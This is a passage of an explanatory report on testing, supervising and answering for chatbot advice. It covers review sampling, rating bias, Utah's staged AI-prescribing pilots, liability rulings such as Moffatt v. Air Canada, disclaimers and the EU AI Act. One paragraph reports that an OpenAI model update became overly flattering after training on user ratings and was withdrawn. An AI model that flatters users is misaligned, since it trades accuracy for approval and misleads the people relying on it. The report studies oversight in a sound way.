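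Marking 300 answers at ten minutes each would take 50 hours, which is too long to repeat after every small edit. Alaska's court system cut its test to 16 questions for much the same reason. The charity could instead use an automatic judge to pick out replies whose advice differs from the approved advice, then mark those and a few of the others.

Reading 50 conversations that software has flagged as dangerous and a random sample of 50 others takes about 17 hours a month. The random sample gives a fair picture of ordinary answers, but a fault that affects one conversation in 100 has only about a 40% chance of appearing in it. The software will miss some dangerous conversations, so the advisers should also search for words like "bailiff" and "locks", including misspellings.

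Each factsheet page needs a named owner and an expiry date, and the search should skip the page after that date. The chatbot will then sometimes have no answer, which is usually better than giving an outdated one.

Users need a way to report mistakes and reach a person. A "report this answer" link should send the whole conversation to an adviser, who can correct the advice while the tenant still has time to act. The volunteer should test the handover to a person at seven on a Friday evening as well as on a weekday morning. If nobody is available, the chatbot should give the emergency number and the time when someone will be.

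The charity should decide in advance who may switch the chatbot off and what would justify it, such as one confirmed answer that could lead to someone losing their home. A shutdown drill may reveal unexpected problems. America.gov stores some of its answers for up to two hours, so on a site like that a bad answer could still reach visitors after staff had disconnected the model. Staff should also use the drill to check that the remaining page shows the helpline number instead of an error message.

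### The cost to privacy

These checks require people to read what tenants wrote, and some tenants will have written about violence at home, unpaid rent or their immigration status. Software can remove names and phone numbers, but "the flat over the chemist" may still identify someone in a small town, especially if the reader is a local volunteer. Removing more detail makes the answers harder to mark, because the right advice may depend on the date of a notice or where the landlord lives.

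Before people type anything, the charity should tell them that staff may read the conversation. Some will then leave out facts the chatbot needs and get a worse answer, but tenants are entitled to make that choice. Only the advisers should read conversations on dangerous topics, and the charity could delete transcripts after three months and keep just the marks. With an automatic judge, staff would read less, but the charity may have to send the conversations to another company.

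Outside reviewers can work with records that don't identify people. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) is a contract with a company whose AI prescribes acne treatments. It forbids the company to sell patients' data and lets outside auditors see individual records only with identifying details removed.

The advisers also need to know what to do if they read that someone is in danger. The charity may have no way to contact that person, which is another reason for the chatbot to offer a handover during the conversation.

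### What thumbs-up ratings leave out

The charity could count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without reading any conversations, which seems to avoid the privacy problem, but very few people give them. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about patients' records at an academic medical centre. Clinicians rated 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6%. For MyCity, the figure was about 3%.

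The clinicians who rated the assistant weren't typical of its users. Trainee doctors used it often but seldom rated it, while nurses rated it much more. In the cardiology department, physicians rejected 9 of the 10 answers they rated, and nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. One physician had asked for a timeline of a patient's history and called the reply "the worst example I've seen of false information being presented". Unell and colleagues think that physicians expected more clinical detail. The physicians may also have noticed errors that the nurse practitioners missed, or received worse answers. A hospital can't tell from the ratings alone, so it would have to compare the answers with the records.

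A tenant usually can't compare the chatbot's answer with the correct one. Suppose an update makes the charity's chatbot give 40 people a month the wrong deadline, as confidently as before. None of them knows the right deadline, so their ratings stay the same, or go up if the new version is friendlier.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. The company later explained that it had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but the company released the update because it had done well in automatic tests and with the small group of users who tried it first.

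### Can ratings show people where to look?

Ratings may still help decide which conversations a person should read. Unell and colleagues used them to train a simple statistical model that predicts, before the assistant answers, whether the clinician will reject the reply. It bases its predictions on the wording of the question, the clinician's job and department, and which of two language models will answer.

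The researchers had 878 rated questions after removing follow-up questions and incomplete records. They trained the predictor on the first eight weeks of ratings and used the next four to choose its settings. For the following 19 weeks, they predicted each week's ratings, compared the predictions with what clinicians did, and retrained the predictor with the new data.

The predictor's AUROC was 0.719, which means that if you pick one rejected answer and one accepted answer at random, there is a 72% chance that it gave the rejected one the higher risk. Guessing would give 50%. When the predictor used only the wording of the question, its AUROC was 0.618, so who was asking mattered a lot. But when the researchers set it to make as many correct yes-or-no predictions as possible, it was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for simply predicting that clinicians would accept every answer.

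Clinicians rejected 168 of the 427 rated answers in the test period. The table compares what reviewers would find at five settings with what they would find on average by picking the same number of answers at random.

| Answers flagged for review | Rejected answers among them | Expected from a random pick | Share of all rejections found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22 | 10 | 13% |
| 135 | 80 | 53 | 48% |
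| 263 | 138 | 103 | 82% |
| 346 | 158 | 136 | 94% |
| 415 | 167 | 163 | 99% |

A reviewer with time to read only 25 answers would find more than twice as many rejected ones by following the predictor, though the advantage shrinks as the reviewer reads more. Unell and colleagues suggest using the settings that find the most rejections to trigger warnings or extra checks, but finding 99% of rejections means flagging 97% of all answers. Clinicians would soon learn to ignore a warning that appeared almost every time.

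A hospital could reasonably use these predictions to choose some of the answers for human review, but not all of them. The predictor predicts which answers clinicians will complain about, and those aren't always the ones with errors. It would direct reviewers towards answers given to cardiology physicians and away from those given to nurse practitioners, who may be receiving errors without noticing them. The researchers could also test it only on answers that somebody had rated. A hospital could spend half of its reviewing time on flagged answers and half on a random sample, then compare how many real errors each half contained. When reviewing past answers, the hospital could also include the answer itself in the predictor's input.

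A small deployer may not have enough data. If 3% of the charity's users left a rating, the charity would get 30 ratings a month and need more than nine months to collect as many as the study used for its first round of training.

### Asking users what they were trying to do

*MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) describes a free browser extension that collects more than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. A group of users can set it up for themselves. After a conversation with ChatGPT, a user clicks an icon and fills in a short form about what happened, what the conversation was for, how it went and how satisfied they were, from 1 to 5. They also paste in a link to the conversation, which the system uses to fetch the full transcript. Users don't need an account, they choose which conversations to submit, and they can delete them later.

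In a two-week trial, 26 American college students submitted 206 reports, of which 194 had usable transcripts. Two researchers read each student's notes and then the transcript, and recorded what went wrong. Students rated the conversations 4.19 out of 5 on average, but 45 conversations (23%) failed to do what the student wanted. One student asked for 25 reputable, up-to-date sources and found only 4 of them useful, but still gave the conversation 4 out of 5. Another sent 16 follow-up messages and noted that about a tenth of the answers were inaccurate, but also gave a 4.

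ChatGPT's most common failure was misunderstanding the request. Conversations with this failure were rated 2.80 on average, while the seven with factual errors averaged 3.57. Ojewale and colleagues think this is because students only partly detected the errors. Seven conversations are too few to be sure, but the pattern is worrying for anyone who relies on ratings to find false answers.

Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for single exchanges. Many people in long conversations are struggling with the chatbot, though a deployer might take the length as a sign that they like it. Reviewers could read the longest conversations first, which requires no ratings.

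The students picked the conversations they thought worth reporting, so the 23% isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails. The researchers also counted a failure only if the student's notes or rating pointed to one, so errors that nobody noticed are missing here too. The charity could partly make up for this by asking some tenants for permission to contact them a month later, when someone who relied on a wrong deadline will probably know.

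A renters' group could use the same method to check a chatbot run by a council or a landlord, as New Yorkers did informally with MyCity. The group would have to adapt the extension, which is currently set up for ChatGPT, and the chatbot being checked would need to let users share a link to their conversations.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

All of these checks find a mistake only after somebody has received it. A deployer can instead have a person approve every answer at first, then relax the supervision as evidence accumulates. On 5 October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot of this kind in Utah. Adults with mild to moderate acne answer questions in an app and scan their face from five angles. An AI system can then prescribe a cream or another skin treatment without a doctor's visit.

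ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the company's plan for reviewing prescriptions. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, physicians review a 10% sample each month and every case involving a side effect or a referral to a clinician. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

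Such conditions are much better than relaxing supervision whenever staff get tired of it, but 100 patients are too few to establish much. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the Wilson interval for the true rate of agreement runs from 89% to 98%. Only perfect agreement would put the whole interval above 95%. The condition on adverse events is even weaker. By the rule of three, seeing no serious events in 100 patients rules out only rates above about 3%. If the true rate were one in 1,000, there would be a 90% chance of seeing none in the first stage. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser said the company had already tested more than 10,000 cases. Those tests are useful evidence about the system's judgement, but less useful for predicting how patients at home will photograph their faces and describe their medical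 history.

Another of Utah's pilots has stricter conditions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000 before the company moves to monthly random samples. Agreement of 99% on 1,000 requests gives a 95% confidence interval from 98.2% to 99.5%.

### What evidence should allow each step?

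An agreement rate doesn't distinguish a dispute over the strength of a cream from a prescription that could harm a pregnant patient. Utah handled this better in an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that reviewers score each disagreement for risk. The State of Utah's early results describe the disagreements as generally mild and report that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That comparison is more informative than a fixed 95%, because physicians might agree with one another only 90% of the time, or 99%. With two physicians reviewing each case, Nolla could make the same comparison. Ideally, the physicians would choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, since it's easy to approve a reasonable-looking prescription that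 you wouldn't have written.

Whether prescriptions can be reviewed afterwards instead of approved beforehand also depends on how quickly a mistake does harm. Using the wrong acne cream for a week is usually unpleasant rather than dangerous, so a weekly review can correct most errors. But it would come too late for a tenant who has a court hearing tomorrow. The charity could therefore let its chatbot answer questions about deposits directly while advisers still approve every reply about eviction. Doctronic's pilot similarly treats each class of drug separately. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class, so good results with one class don't exempt another from these checks.

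Before moving to a 10% sample, Nolla needs evidence that the sample would catch the mistakes that matter. If 300 patients get prescriptions in a month and 1% of those are wrong, a sample of 30 has only a 26% chance of including a wrong one. Nolla could test the sample during the second stage, while physicians are still reviewing everything. It would draw the 10% sample, add the cases with side effects or referrals, and count how many of the known mistakes that smaller set contains. If the full review found 12 mistakes and the smaller set contained 2, the company should keep the full review or choose a larger sample.

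Some critics doubt that supervision should be reduced at all. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warns that in such pilots human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical judgement and that the state had told it about the pilot only after it was live. The state refused, partly because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, and said it could change or cancel the pilot if safety targets weren't met. The state included board members in developing Nolla's pilot.

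Checking only a sample leaves most patients without a second check, as Public Citizen rightly says. But doctors' prescriptions don't usually get a second doctor's review either, so it is more useful to ask whether the AI has earned the same trust. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that some medical experts accept AI prescribing in principle but want standards comparable to those for doctors, who train for years before they get a licence.

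Unlike a doctor, a chatbot can also be replaced overnight by a different model under the same name. If Nolla changed the model behind its app in the third stage, the agreement figures from the first two stages would describe a system no longer in use. The contract requires every party to sign any change to the methods and safety procedures in Nolla's proposal, which gives the state a chance to ask for new evidence. The charity has no regulator to do this, so its trustees should make it a rule that whenever the model changes, advisers again approve replies on dangerous topics until the new model has passed the tests.

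## Who answers for a wrong answer, and does a disclaimer help?

Even a well-monitored chatbot will sometimes mislead someone, who may lose money or a legal right as a result. The best-known ruling on who should pay is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal settled a refund dispute. New York's small business commissioner thought a case like this couldn't happen to government.

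### What Air Canada's chatbot promised

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied on 17 November. Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow claims after the journey.

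Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal said the airline hadn't explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of the website against another. The airline also relied on the terms of its tariff, but that defence failed because it didn't give the tribunal a copy.

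Moffatt won a claim of negligent misrepresentation. A customer making this claim must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they lost out by reasonably relying on it. Of these, carelessness matters most to anyone who runs a chatbot. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but didn't specify what reasonable care would have involved. Air Canada gave no information about the kind of chatbot it used, and the ruling mentions no test results, so the tribunal had little evidence of care to weigh against the wrong answer.

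The tribunal awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the reduced fare. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02, which is a trivial sum for an airline unless many customers get the same false promise.

Air Canada had to pay Moffatt, but no court has to follow the tribunal's decision. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision. Steve Hedley of University College Cork called it "a low-level decision" and thought the analysis rather superficial, in an email thread among legal academics (Daly, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, 2024). The chatbot also may not have used a language model. Moffatt's conversation with it took place shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it could have been choosing from prewritten replies. The reasoning would apply either way, because the tribunal treated a chatbot's reply like any other text on a company's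 website.

### Rulings since then

In May 2026 two German courts also held companies responsible for what their AI systems had written. One case concerned Aesthetify, which offers cosmetic treatments and had a chatbot on its website for booking appointments and answering questions. According to *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026), the chatbot described the company's two managing directors as "specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery". Both are doctors, but neither has that title. The judgment is available from Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer group that brought the case, and records that the website had never called the directors specialists. But the website had advertised that some of the company's other doctors were. The chatbot may have attached those doctors' titles to the directors.

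The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. The court also rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) considers that rejection consistent with the Air Canada ruling. The judgment wasn't yet final in June, and the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

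The German case is in one way stricter than the Canadian one. Verbraucherzentrale NRW didn't need to find a customer who had lost money, and under German competition law a court can order a company to stop even if the company wasn't careless. Records of thorough testing therefore wouldn't have been a defence for Aesthetify, though they might have helped Air Canada.

The other German case concerned AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results. When someone searched for a publisher's online shop together with the German word for a scam, Google's summary described the shop as known for dubious business practices, including subscription traps. The publishers argued that the software had confused them with other companies. In its judgment of 28 May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, treated the summaries as Google's own content, so Google couldn't use the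 legal protections for search engines and hosting services. The court also rejected Google's argument that users were responsible for checking the results, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The ruling is an interim injunction (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*), and Xpert.Digital (2026) reports that Google intends to appeal.

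Google had labelled the summaries as AI and linked parts of the text to sources. Neither measure helped the publishers much, because they weren't the readers. A deployer whose chatbot might describe other people or companies should expect the same problem, because a warning to users doesn't repair the reputation of whoever the chatbot has described.

Anyone who relies on a system prompt will also find such an order difficult to comply with, and the Munich court can fine Google up to €250,000 for each breach. A company in Aesthetify's position would be safer if a program intercepted every question about its doctors' qualifications and displayed a fixed answer.

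In February 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The regulator alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's output was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000, and it can no longer claim that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

These decisions all hold the organisation that offers the system responsible, but they are few and mostly early: a small claim, a judgment open to appeal and an interim order. Many countries have no ruling yet. In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) found no reported South African case about a chatbot, though they think courts there could well adopt the Canadian reasoning. Reported cases are probably not typical, because most companies would rather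 refund a few hundred dollars than argue in public.

### The maker's share

None of these decisions divides the blame between a deployer and a separate company that made the model. The Canadian tribunal didn't discuss who had built Air Canada's chatbot, and Google runs its summaries on its own models. Users do sue makers directly. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a Florida pastor's allegation that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. But his claim is about OpenAI's own product, so even a ruling in his favour might reveal little about who is responsible for a custom chatbot's errors.

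For now, how responsibility is divided between maker and deployer depends mostly on their contract, and makers' terms put much of the burden on the deployer. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy treats legal guidance and healthcare as high-risk when the output goes to consumers. A qualified professional must review such advice before it reaches anyone, and the deployer must disclose that it uses AI.

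Under these terms, the tenants' charity's chatbot can probably explain how deposit protection works, since that isn't tailored advice. Telling a particular tenant how to respond to an eviction notice is much closer to tailored advice, and if the charity had broken the maker's rules, it would have a poor case against the maker. Having an adviser approve every reply about eviction would solve much of this problem. The charity should also ask the maker in writing whether its intended use is allowed, and check the terms again whenever they change.

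### The case for a disclaimer

A deployer that knows its chatbot can make things up should tell users, because those who don't know this have no reason to check its answers. A warning is easy to add, and *Business Law Today* advises companies to warn consumers of an AI tool's limitations.

A disclaimer can also have legal force. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the English case behind much of the modern law on careless statements, a bank gave a favourable reference for a company that then failed. The judges accepted that careless advice could make the adviser liable, but the bank won because it had given the reference "without responsibility". A clear warning could similarly make it less reasonable to rely on a chatbot. The Air Canada ruling doesn't exclude this, because it mentions no warning and the airline never produced its contract terms.

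Consumers have more protection than the advertising agency that lost that case. In Britain, a business can't use a notice to escape liability to a consumer for death or injury caused by its negligence, and its other exclusions must be fair. One of the academics in the email thread wondered whether Air Canada's terms would have been upheld against a consumer. A judge may be unsympathetic to a public body or company that tells people to use its chatbot for official information and then tells them not to rely on it.

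### Do people read warnings and check answers?

Almost nobody reads a warning buried in terms of use. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network whose terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% missed this.

Expressing uncertainty within the answer seems to work better than a disclaimer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from an invented AI search engine. When the AI's answers included first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as the one in the title, people agreed with it less often and got more of the questions right, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers.

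Such phrases help most when they appear on answers that are likely to be wrong. A notice under every reply doesn't tell the reader which ones to doubt. The deployer may not know either, because models can be consistently wrong, as in the radiology study. A deployer that knows which fact is missing can write a better warning. For the pensioner who asked GOV.UK Chat about the winter fuel payment, "this assumes you have no other income" would have been far more useful than a reminder that AI makes mistakes.

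For a disclaimer to help, people also have to be able to check the chatbot's answers. Participants in the Oxford trial often couldn't, and even experts can miss invented citation details. New York's MyCity chatbot also contradicted its own disclaimer when asked.

### What happens if the warning has to do the work

Suppose the tenants' charity skips its tests and relies on a notice that users should check every answer. The chatbot answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong. Each check takes ten minutes, and users who check find 80% of the errors.

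| Users who check | Errors they catch | Users still misled | Time users spend checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 46 | 17 hours |
| 50% | 20 | 30 | 83 hours |
| 100% | 40 | 10 | 167 hours |

The notice would halve the number of people misled only if it led almost two-thirds of users to check their answers. They would spend about four hours for each error they caught, mostly confirming correct answers. If the charity instead halved the error rate by fixing its documents, it would get the same result without asking users to check.

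The main objection to telling people to verify everything is that someone who has to spend ten minutes finding and reading the right page could have done that without the chatbot. The people most likely to need the chatbot, such as those who struggle with official English, are also likely to find checking hardest.

The objection is weaker when checking is much quicker than searching. If each reply linked to the exact paragraph that supports it, and reading that paragraph took one minute, all 1,000 users could check their replies in about 17 hours in total. The chatbot would then work like a good search engine, which is still valuable. Telling users to check the source is reasonable for a lawyer who would read the cited case anyway, but much less so for a tenant who has been locked out at night.

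The charity can also measure whether its notice works by counting how often users open the links. If users open only 3% of the links, the notice is protecting very few people. The charity could also run a small trial, giving volunteers some deliberately wrong answers, with or without the notice, and counting how many they catch. It should correct those answers before the volunteers leave.

### What the rules require

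The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law on the subject, but its terms are confusing for anyone who runs a custom chatbot. An organisation that develops a chatbot, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name can count as a "provider", which has its own duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a public authority that builds a chatbot in-house. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

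Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that people know, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission says this is meant to help people make informed decisions and avoid relying on the system too much. It adds that the notice doesn't make a chatbot's output lawful. The duty is also narrower than a typical disclaimer, since telling people they are talking to an AI doesn't tell them how often it is wrong.

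The Act sets no accuracy test for an ordinary chatbot that gives information. Its heavier duties apply only to high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* lists credit scoring as an example. A chatbot that explains a heating grant is probably not high-risk, but a system that decides who gets the grant could be.

Deployers of high-risk systems will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires them to keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. If the tenants' charity ran such a system in the EU, it would have to reconsider any plan to delete transcripts after three months. An organisation that counts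 as the provider of a high-risk system will have further duties, including some on accuracy.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The regulation also softened the duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level.

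In the United States, the most relevant official guidance is NIST's voluntary *Generative AI Profile* (2024). It advises organisations to check sources and citations before launch and during use, and not to draw broad conclusions about a system from narrow or anecdotal tests. A demonstration to the trustees would be a test of this kind, even if it went well.

| Source of the duty | Status in December 2026 | What it asks of the organisation |
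|---|---|---|
| Liability and consumer law | Binding, but varies by country | Not to mislead people, and in some claims to take reasonable care |
| AI Act: notice to users | Binding since August 2026 | To make clear that the chatbot is AI |
| AI Act: staff knowledge | Binding | To support staff in understanding AI |
| AI Act: high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Oversight, monitoring, logs and incident reports |
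| The maker's usage policy | Binding by contract | Often, to involve a professional in high-stakes advice |
| NIST's profile | Advice | To test before launch and keep checking |

An organisation could therefore meet the AI Act's current duties for an ordinary chatbot without testing its answers at all. Some regulators require more. Utah, for example, makes each stage of its acne pilot depend on agreement with physicians. Elsewhere, the strongest legal reason to test is that a deployer may have to show that it took reasonable care.

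Test records can also count against the organisation that keeps them. If the charity finds that its chatbot gets 8% of dangerous questions wrong and launches it anyway with a disclaimer, a tenant's lawyer could use the test to show that the charity knew about the danger. Not testing wouldn't be much of a defence, though, since Air Canada lost without any test results in evidence. The charity would be in a much better position if its records showed that it had found the errors and stopped the chatbot from answering those questions.
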